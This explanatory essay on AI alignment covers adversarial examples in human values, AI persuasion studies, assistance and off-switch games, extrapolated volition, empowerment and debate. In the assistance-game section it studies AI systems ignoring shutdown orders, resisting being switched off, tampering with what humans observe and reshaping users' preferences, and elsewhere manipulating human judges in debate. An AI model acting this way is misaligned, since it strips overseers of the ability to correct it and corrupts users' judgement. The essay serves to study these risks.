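Another commenter asked what it could mean for human values to have adversarial examples. A classifier that labels a picture of a bird as a bicycle is wrong because the picture shows a bird. But if Alice's values are the standard for judging outcomes, there seems to be no other standard by which they could be wrong. They might be inconsistent or change over time, but those problems are different from being wrong.

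The answer depends on the kind of failure. Alice's values may not cover a case. For example, nothing in her life has settled whether a saved game that nobody will resume contains anyone she has harmed, so she may have no view for an assistant to discover. Alternatively, she may have a view that she would give up after learning more and thinking carefully. She might be delighted by a drug that abolishes boredom, until she realises that she used to visit her friends because she was bored. Or she may hold a view only because she was manipulated into it. Such a view can be stable, like that of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

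Whether these count as errors depends on what makes something good for her:

| What sets the standard | No view about the case | A view she would reject on reflection | A view produced by manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | A gap, not an error | Not an error until she changes her mind | Not an error |
| What she would endorse on reflection | A gap only if reflection reaches no verdict | An error | An error if proper reflection would undo the manipulation |
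| Something independent of her views, such as pleasure or an objective list | A gap in her views, though there may still be a right answer | Usually an error, though her reflection could be wrong instead | An error if it leads her away from the right answer |

The commenter's objection therefore works if her present preferences are the standard. Even then, she can be mistaken about facts, such as what the drug does. But few desire theorists take present preferences as the standard, and on all the other views she can be wrong. Nor is every change of mind a failure on those views. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, says in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018) that he expects and wants his stated preferences to change as he learns more.

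The commenter also doubted that values produce random preferences in alien situations. They expected to be indifferent between two completely alien outcomes, and thought any later preference would probably come from learning more about the outcomes, which is a change in belief. The commenter added that a basic value is arbitrary anyway, because if there were a further reason for it, that reason would be the basic value.

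Dai had no formal definition of an arbitrary value, but he thought people can tell more arbitrary values from less arbitrary ones. A value about familiar situations that someone learned as a child seems less arbitrary than one she has because a cosmic ray struck her brain. A value produced by randomly extrapolating to new situations seems closer to the one caused by the cosmic ray. He suggested using philosophical reasoning to find out whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases.

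He partly accepted the point about indifference. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of a situation, not directly to the physical world. If a situation is too alien for people to model, they cannot evaluate it. The danger is then greatest when a situation is familiar enough to provoke a reaction but too strange for that reaction to be reliable. The creatures in the game are an example, since they resemble both animals and software.

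The difference between indifference and random reactions matters a great deal once a system starts searching. Suppose that an assistant compares 10,000 familiar plans with 100 unfamiliar ones. Alice rates the familiar plans accurately, and her ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her ratings of the unfamiliar plans also average 0 but are unrelated to her welfare. The result depends on how strongly she reacts to these plans:

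| Her ratings of unfamiliar plans | Average top rating among them | Chance that one of them wins |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (always 0) | 0 | Practically none |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 2.5 | 1 per cent |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 5.0 | About 90 per cent |

The best familiar plan has an average rating of about 3.9. If she reacts twice as strongly to unfamiliar plans as to familiar ones, an unfamiliar plan will usually win, even though these plans make up only 1 per cent of the list. Her approval of the winner would then give no information about whether it is good for her. A system that treated her reactions to unfamiliar plans as missing data would avoid this, but it would need a way to recognise unfamiliar plans.

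Another commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never identify the cases in which their values fail. The commenter added that if people can identify these cases, as many do with social media addiction, then their complete values are sound, and an accurate AI model of people will reflect this. But people can make a mistake before they identify it. Alice might recognise an addiction after two years, while the assistant acts on the approval she gave on the first day. An accurate model of her would help only if the assistant gave her later judgement more weight.

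### Would a well-meaning system avoid the problem?

Most people think it is wrong to corrupt someone's values. An AI that shared Alice's values would presumably think so too, and a very intelligent AI could foresee the danger better than Dai did. This objection is serious because Dai's argument is about systems that are trying to help.

Dai replied that some people will not have thought of the problem or will not care much about it, and that under some designs their AIs will be no more careful than they are. He thought that not caring was probably a mistake and that helping people correct it would benefit everyone.

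He also saw a difficulty for people who do care. If technology advances faster than moral understanding, an AI will face many choices that it cannot settle from what it knows of Alice's values. It would have to ask her, but explaining an unfamiliar choice to her can influence her answer. A very cautious AI might be unable to decide, or might keep choosing safe options that are much worse than the best available. A less cautious AI might corrupt her values despite trying hard not to.

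Refusing all influence would not solve this. Someone who is certain of a few simple values can tell her AI to block any message that might change them, but someone who thinks she still has moral learning to do would, by doing the same, lose messages she could learn from. Dai expected this asymmetry to matter if different people's AIs compete to change the values of one another's owners. Shah asked why he had singled out this form of competition. According to *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Dai answered that advanced AIs might be very good at cooperating, but on terms that reflect the balance of power between them and so may favour simple values over complex and uncertain ones. Shah found this plausible but was not confident.

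### Reasoning and instinct as safety checks

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong outside their current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should help them detect misleading cases. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool image classifiers with inputs very close to the training data.

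Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements if people had enough time and could discuss matters with others who meant well. But he thought it was often wrong in the short or medium term, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to reach correct judgements even in the long term. He suggested that an extremely persuasive but wrong argument is the equivalent of an adversarial example for explicit reasoning. Shah agreed on balance, but still thought the case was less clear for explicit reasoning than for intuition.

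The commenter cousin_it held nearly the opposite view to Shah's, arguing that reflection is the danger and instinct the safeguard. Someone following a grand theory of society may conclude that she should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while feeling instinctively that so much killing is wrong. Dai introduced the game of sentient creatures in reply. He argued that gut instincts are formed from a narrow range of experience, so there is little reason to trust them on whether to delete a copy of a digital creature. He accepted that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better.

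He later proposed that instinct and reasoning check each other. When they disagree, people feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. He thought this protects people from one another much of the time, although he counted Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories among the cases where it failed. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and reasons her way to it, or if she is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the warning works, it may be unclear what someone confused about her own values should do next.

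Dai doubted that the check would hold against a much stronger search, and the arithmetic only partly supports him. Suppose instinct and reasoning each wrongly approve one harmful plan in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past both, though a search through a million harmful plans would still find about 100 that do. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the number could be as high as 10,000. Shah mentioned that in machine learning, an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others, so combining models mostly doesn't help. But instinct and reasoning may differ more than two image classifiers do.

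### Why the usual remedy does not transfer

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some inputs lead people to behave badly by the standards they would endorse on reflection, and that manipulating someone's values is much easier than deliberating correctly. But he asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed quite different in the two cases.

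The main solution in machine learning is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds inputs that fool a model and trains the model to get them right. Aleksander Madry and colleagues stated the aim as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's adjustable settings and L measures the model's error. The attacker chooses the change δ, of size at most ε, that causes the most error, and the trainer adjusts θ to minimise this worst-case error.

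This method is hard to apply to human values. Someone has to supply the correct label, y. For images, researchers assume that a slightly altered picture of a bird still shows a bird, but nobody knows the correct labels for unprecedented ways of living. Dai later pointed out that asking people for the labels would be slow and expensive, and would rely on the judgements that are in doubt. He added that the method needs a limit on what the attacker can do, but a superintelligent system optimising the universe may have no such limit. Finally, the trainer has to adjust θ, which here would mean retraining Alice's values, the kind of influence that the remedy is supposed to prevent.

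Christiano's reply is therefore right about remedies, but it leaves open how common bad inputs are. Alice's assistant could avoid most trouble by staying close to ordinary life if people misjudge only rare and peculiar cases. But if Dai is right that people judge sensibly in only a small range of situations, many attractive improvements may fall outside that range.

### Images that mislead people

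Experiments on vision show that searches can find errors in human perception. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images to fool several classifiers at once, then showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations shifted people's answers towards the category the researchers had chosen.

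People may make such errors only because they have so little time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asking, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. However, they had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and slightly favouring one is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat.

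Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used adversarial training to make image classifiers harder to fool, then searched for alterations that still changed these classifiers' answers. The same alterations often changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The largest alterations measured 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people.

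The contrast with random alterations is most relevant to Alice because an evaluator can be completely reliable under random disturbance and still fail when a search picks the disturbance. The result also suggests that a classifier whose errors are more like a person's is better at finding that person's errors. As with the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, a more accurate model of Alice's judgement would make fewer mistakes itself but could be better at finding hers.

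These experiments tested perception, not values. Participants misjudged what a picture showed, for example by briefly seeing a dog as a cat, and the researchers could check what it actually showed. The experiments make Dai's claim more plausible mainly by removing one reason to doubt it, the idea that only artificial systems make errors of this kind.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Animal behaviour offers evidence about motivation, which is closer to values. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. They are examples of extremal Goodhart in animals, because responding to size or contrast worked well enough in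 nature, where no real egg was large enough for natural selection to favour an upper limit.

The examples fit Dai's idea of irresistible options and are a reason not to rely on instinct alone. But the bird makes a mistake by the standard of reproduction, which is not the same as its welfare or anything it values. Contraception defeats the reproductive function of sexual desire, yet most people who use it are not making a mistake by their own standards. In a human parallel, the exaggerated version would have to draw people towards something they would reject on reflection or that does them no good.

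There is some evidence that human values can fail in unfamiliar situations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want their AI companion more while liking it less. A hedonist has reason to count this as a failure of motivation, since the wanting no longer leads to pleasure. But the trial does not show that any option is irresistible.

### AI persuasion

Dai's worry about persuasive but wrong arguments is the easiest of the four to test. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens the idea that long experience with human persuaders keeps people safe. It does not show that anyone's values changed or that the donations were mistakes, since a donor who already cared about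 a cause may have learned that a charity serves it well.

Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Evidence and explicit reasoning can therefore correct a belief that someone has held for years, as Shah's reply would suggest.

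The direction depends on what the system's designers reward. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changes to their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This is close to the mechanism that Dai described, because nobody had set out to make the models inaccurate. But the errors were mostly about facts. Someone who supports a policy because of a false statistic may change her mind once she learns the true one, without any change in what she values.

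*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants read one of these answers and then judged a dilemma of this kind. Their judgements moved towards the advice, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

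The advice pointed both ways, so if there is a right answer, it must have moved some people away from it. If there is none, the result is better evidence that their values did not settle the case, and so a few sentences could sway them. Shah had also noted that people's answers to such dilemmas vary widely. Both readings support a modest version of Dai's claim, that moral judgement is easy to sway on hard and unfamiliar questions. They offer much less support for the idea that an argument could overturn a settled conviction, such as Alice's view that she should not abandon her sister.

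## Replacing stated preferences with a better target

Alice's words, choices and approval can all mislead her assistant, so its designers might give it a different target. Researchers have proposed several, and each removes some of the weaknesses described so far. But any replacement still has to produce a score, and a strong search can exploit errors in that score too.

### Treating her preferences as unknown

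In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the reward as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the system, and θ describes what the person wants. The system starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by watching what the person does.

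In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she considered only her own turn. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Both therefore do better when she chooses items that teach the robot what she values and the robot learns from her choice.

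This approach helps most when people leave out something they care about. If Alice asks for a higher income, the assistant treats her request as evidence of what she wants, not a complete description. It remains unsure how much she values time with her family, so it has a reason to ask before doing anything that would reduce that time.

The value of asking depends on how unsure the assistant is and how reliable the person's answers are. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman also called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she accepts, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses,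 she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

Neth then makes the assistant more confident and allows for misleading answers. The assistant might mishear Alice's reply, or she might deceive herself or lie. If the range is −10 to 90 and the answer it receives is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking outright is worth 40, so the assistant stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

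| Possible value of the booking | Book without asking | Ask, with perfect answers | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 30 to 50 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about an action's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to let a person decide is

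Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, so π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to its value. The other term is the expected loss if her corrections were random. The robot defers if Δ is positive, which requires that it is uncertain enough about what she wants and that she is rational enough. If it is certain what she wants, it has reason to defer only if she is perfectly rational. Not deferring is sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. Making the robot permanently unsure is not a solution, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful.

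The protection therefore relies on accurate prior assumptions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives the robot a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function that makes it count a 52-point penalty as a bonus. The penalty applies half the time, so the error and the penalty occur together in 5 per cent of cases. In those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and the person loses 50 points. She therefore loses 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points she can gain at most, so she would do better not to use the robot. Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders fixes the problem in this game, but the problem returns if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give the order.

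Learning can also end the protection. In the last row of the table, the assistant has learned enough to be sure that the booking is good, so her answer can only make things worse. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. They add that a system able to foresee this stage may resist being switched off earlier, so that it can act on what it expects to learn. Defenders reply that if the system has learned what she really wants, nothing is lost when it stops deferring. That is correct, but to learn what she wants, the system needs sound assumptions for interpreting her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

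A search over many plans would favour those that look good because of mistakes in these assumptions. If the prior gives too little weight to solitude, for example, the top plans may be full of parties, and the assistant may treat Alice's refusals as noise. The assistant may also gain by controlling what she knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a finding that when the human sees only part of the situation, assistance games can encourage a system to tamper with what she observes. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the system defer less.

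The standard game assumes that Alice's preferences, θ, are fixed. If they can change, the assistant may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, and Neth notes that a working off switch would not remove it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

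Researchers have made progress on the practical difficulties. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than earlier work on assistance games could handle. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that can ask users to clarify their requests. Its experiments give the assistant an imperfect model of the user, which makes the test more realistic, but another language model stands in for the human user.

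### Correcting preferences for bias

Behavioural welfare economics still judges welfare by people's preferences but tries to correct for their mistakes. In a common version, the target is what Alice would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. This should correct for framing effects and present bias, and it would let the assistant ignore her Thursday cravings if they count as lapses.

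The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious version. They count one option as better than another only if a person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. An analyst may first discard choices made in conditions known to cause mistakes. The resulting ranking contains no cycles, so nobody can use it to run a money pump. But it leaves many pairs of options unranked. If Alice prefers cooking on Sundays and takeaway on Thursdays, neither counts as better unless the analyst discards one set of choices.

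In a 2016 critique of this field, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Correcting for bias then means working out what the inner agent wants. They doubt that this agent exists. Suppose a man in a cafeteria chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the display. Perfect reasoning would not tell him which he really prefers, because he could know all about the effect of the display and still want cake more when it is in front of him. If so, his choices contain no error, and there is no consistent preference behind them to recover.

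*Constructive Alignment* reviews some psychology research that fits this view. People often form their preferences only when asked. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak. An assistant that asks Alice to choose between two flats might therefore create the preference it meant to measure.

The critique applies less to errors of fact. If Alice orders a curry because she thinks it contains no nuts, the assistant can correct her without any theory of an inner self. The critique applies most when the inconsistency is the only mistake anyone can point to.

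A strong search can exploit the correction itself. Suppose the assistant believes that Alice values everything in the future at only 0.6 times its true worth, when in fact she has no such bias. She is indifferent between a treat today worth 6 and a holiday later, so the assistant concludes that the holiday is really worth 6/0.6 = 10. A plan that gives up pleasures worth 9 now for the holiday scores +1, but its true value to her is −3. If the assistant compares thousands of plans, those with the highest scores will tend to demand large sacrifices now for benefits later. Her complaints would not help, because someone with present bias would make the same ones.

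### What people would want on reflection

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a more ambitious target, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B.

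In 2012, Paul Christiano tried to make a similar idea precise in a proposal for indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for finding the goal instead of the goal itself. Researchers record enough data about a person to define a mathematical model of her. They then define a process in which the modelled person thinks for an extremely long time, with the help of a powerful computer, and writes down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise that function. Nobody has to run the process, because the AI can reason about its likely result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write out.

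Both proposals would remove errors due to haste, ignorance and flattery. An assistant would gain nothing by soothing Alice tonight if her reflective self would see through it. But reflection may have no single result. Suppose 20 arguments bear on how Alice should live, and the ones she hears early affect how she judges the rest. She could hear them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. If different orders lead to different conclusions, a system free to choose the order could, in effect, choose the conclusion. Averaging over all the orders would remove this freedom, but it might only show that she would be split between several incompatible views.

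People may also disagree with one another after reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that some people are sadists, and that any target based on human preferences probably needs a procedure for combining different people's preferences. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be slow to act on agreement and quick to notice objections. Loosening this rule lets the system do more, but also makes it override minorities more often. The problem matters less for Alice's assistant. Dale and Saad suggest that aligning an assistant to one person's preferences may be fine if it can significantly affect only that person, but that the same isn't true of a system that could shape humanity's whole future.

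The idealised people's values could still be wrong. Dale and Saad adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you discover that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection has affected human values in the same way, by favouring those that helped people reproduce whether or not they were correct. If so, more reflection might make people's values consistent without making them right. The argument is very controversial. It also has less force for anyone who thinks that moral facts depend on human attitudes, because on that view there is no independent truth that evolved values could fail to match.

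Wei Dai, who raised the worry about values in unfamiliar situations, proposed using both idealised and actual people. The idealised people are computer emulations of humans living together in a safe, familiar and supportive virtual environment, where nobody can manipulate them. The AI's final goal refers to what they would conclude. Simulating them would take too much computing power, so the designers tell the AI that it can learn about their conclusions from actual humans. If a persuasive system later corrupts the actual humans, the AI can stop relying on them once it can work out its goal more directly.

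Rohin Shah doubted that people kept in a safe environment would be good judges of circumstances they had never experienced. An idealised person would presumably choose not to be tortured, for instance, even if it would help her judge a case involving torture. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Shah then agreed that he had misunderstood the purpose of the safe environment, which is to let people have difficult experiences when they are ready for them.

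Christiano also mentioned two ways the idealisation might distort people's judgement. Vladimir Slepnev had pointed out that people might realise they were probably in a simulation and change their behaviour. Dai had noted that a selfish person might use her authority to benefit her simulated self instead of her real one. A safe environment protects against outside manipulation but not against either of these problems.

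In practice, the biggest weakness is that nobody can check the system's predictions about what a person would endorse after very long reflection. Developers can test an assistant's predictions of Alice's ratings by showing her more plans, but they can't show plans to a version of her that has reflected for a thousand years. A search for the plan she would most endorse after such reflection could therefore exploit a prediction error without anyone finding out. Developers could at least test predictions about shorter reflection by asking Alice for her view after a month of reading and discussion, but accuracy over a month may be weak evidence of accuracy over a thousand years.

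### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards. Alice's assistant would then resemble a good dietitian, who gives honest advice within her field and does not try to maximise her clients' satisfaction, or even their overall welfare.

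This removes much of the reward for influencing Alice. If the standard is that the assistant must state the known risks of a diet, it gains nothing by making her less worried about them. The standard doesn't change with her mood, and she can hold contradictory preferences without giving the assistant a cycle to exploit. Roles also limit what a system may do. An assistant whose role is to suggest meals should not rearrange her friendships, even if that would improve her diet.

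Someone who favours preferences as the target can reply that the standards have to come from somewhere. If they are good because people would agree to them, then the real target is what people would agree to, which depends on what they want. Dale and Saad mention a related target, acting in ways that nobody could reasonably reject, and observe that many such normative ideas are hard to formalise or measure. The two approaches still differ in practice, because a role's standards can be public and specific, so that Alice can see when the assistant breaks one, whereas a model of her preferences may be impossible to inspect.

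Negotiation is also slow. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, proposes that AI systems use shortcuts to estimate what people would agree to. This makes the approach more practical, but the estimate is another proxy, and a system could exploit its errors.

Norms can also fail in the same way as Arbital's list of banned drugs, by leaving gaps. Dietitians' standards were developed for people who see a client for an hour and have limited powers of persuasion, so they may not cover an assistant that talks to Alice every evening and remembers everything. A system that kept to these standards but otherwise maximised her approval would find whatever they left out. The people who negotiate new standards can also be misled, or cycle among options like the voters in McKelvey's theorem. Norms therefore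 work best if the system treats them as a description of its job rather than as limits within which to maximise some other score.

### Preserving the ability to choose

Another possibility is for the system to leave aside what Alice wants and increase her power to get it. Researchers call this power empowerment, and often define it as

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is her action, S′ is the later state of the world, and I measures how much information, in bits, the action gives about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. With 16 possible outcomes she has 4 bits, and doubling the number adds one more.

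An assistant with this objective doesn't need to learn Alice's preferences, so it cannot misread them. Persuading her to settle for less wouldn't raise its score either. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis and colleagues trained a programming assistant to leave important decisions to the programmer. Eighteen people compared it with another assistant and preferred it 78 per cent of the time. It made fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. This is encouraging, though the study was small and tested help with code, where people usually know what they are trying to do.

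The measure's main weakness is that it counts options regardless of their value. Suppose that 4 of Alice's 16 possible evenings involve her sister. An assistant that made those 4 impossible but added 100 new ones, each with a different takeaway menu, would leave her with 112 possible evenings and raise her empowerment from 4 bits to 6.8. Weighting options by their value would prevent this, but that would again require a measure of value. The objective also penalises commitments. Getting married or promising to look after a friend's child closes off many options, and some people make such commitments partly for that reason.

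More power for one person can mean less for another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, also from 2025, Claire Yang and colleagues placed an assistant in simple simulated worlds with more than one human. When the assistant maximised one human's empowerment, it could greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. When it considered both humans' empowerment, it did less of this harm, but its user got less reward. Alice's assistant might similarly increase her control over her evenings by making her friends easier to command.

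*Constructive Alignment* avoids some of these problems by using empowerment only as a constraint, not as something to maximise. The assistant still needs another account of Alice's well-being to decide what to do within that constraint.

### Would a list of goods do better?

An objective list could provide that account. Suppose designers tell the assistant to promote Alice's health, friendships, knowledge and achievements, whatever she thinks of them. Flattering her or lowering her ambitions would not raise its score. The assistant would still aim to promote these goods if hardship had led her to expect too little.

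The designers still have to rely on human judgement to choose the goods and decide how much each one matters. If they leave out solitude, the assistant will sacrifice it whenever doing so helps with anything on the list, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. The designers' judgement may be better than Alice's on a Thursday evening, since they can take years and consult many people, but any mistake they make will affect everyone who uses the system.

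They also have to measure each good. Doctors can measure blood pressure fairly well, but no instrument measures friendship. If the assistant counts hours spent with friends, it can raise the score by filling Alice's week with people she barely likes. If it asks her how close she feels to them, her feelings affect the score again, which rewards the assistant for flattering her.

How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Suppose that plans vary equally in their effects on her health and her friendships, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The assistant measures both effects, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 for health and 2 for friendship, and adds the two measurements. If these quantities are normally distributed and independent, the total has a variance of 1 + 0.04 + 1 + 4 = 6.04. On average, about two-thirds of the winning plan's lead over the average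 plan is then error in the measurement of friendship, and only about a sixth is a real improvement in her friendships. Halving the standard deviation of the friendship error would cut its share to about a third.

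## Protecting the judgement of the people who evaluate the system

Whatever target designers choose, somebody's judgement affects the score, whether it is Alice's, a rater's or that of the people who wrote the list of goods. Several safeguards leave this influence in place and are designed to make the judges harder to mislead.

### Debate and amplification

Suppose Alice's assistant recommends a flat that is £400 a month cheaper but an hour further from her friends. She notices the saving first and would probably approve. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system argue the other side. Their method, called debate, has four steps:

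1. One system argues that Alice should move, and an equally capable one argues that she should stay.
2. They take turns presenting arguments and answering each other.
3. Alice decides which of them is right.
4. Training rewards the system she chose.

If the first system claims that Alice would still see her friends twice a week, she may not think to question it. The second system can win by pointing out that the last train home leaves at nine. The method relies on lies being easier to expose than to tell convincingly, which would make honesty the best way to win.

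Debating every claim would take too long. If each claim rested on three others, there would be 81 questions to settle four levels down. The debaters can instead dispute one claim, then one of the three beneath it, and so on, until after four steps they reach something Alice can check, such as a train timetable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares this to a game of Go, which follows a single path through the possible moves but still gives evidence about which player is stronger.

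A dishonest debater can exploit this shortcut with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a practical amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a version of debate that should make such arguments lose. One system splits its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

Amplification also splits a hard question into parts, but a person checks the answer to every part. Alice might ask AI helpers how much she would save after train fares, how often she sees each friend now, and how many of those visits she would still make if the journey were longer. She checks the answers and combines them into a verdict. Developers then train a system to reach such verdicts directly, and use it as the helper for harder questions.

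Nobody has to judge a whole plan at once, but small errors add up. If Alice had a 1 per cent chance of getting each of 81 separate questions wrong, she would have a 56 per cent chance of making at least one mistake, and a system trained on the result could carry it into later rounds. Some harms also don't show up in any single part. In the earlier example of 20 flats, each three minutes further away than the last, Alice would have approved every step.

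### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with a "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), earlier experiments with debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Longer debates did better when the AI systems could quote from a text that the judges could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people chose the wrong answer in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates.

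People also bring their own beliefs to a decision. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 per cent after). But when people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49 per cent kept it.

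*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

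About half of that gain could have come from debates that only made misinformed people unsure, because they had to choose between two statements and a guess would be right 50 per cent of the time. In a larger pool of people who had seen debates, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A system could therefore give less weight to hesitant verdicts.

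In both experiments the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time. An assistant trying to be accurate would presumably mislead people less often, so these results may overstate how much debate would improve on ordinary advice.

People judging a debate can also be persuaded by things that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit a common bias, verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

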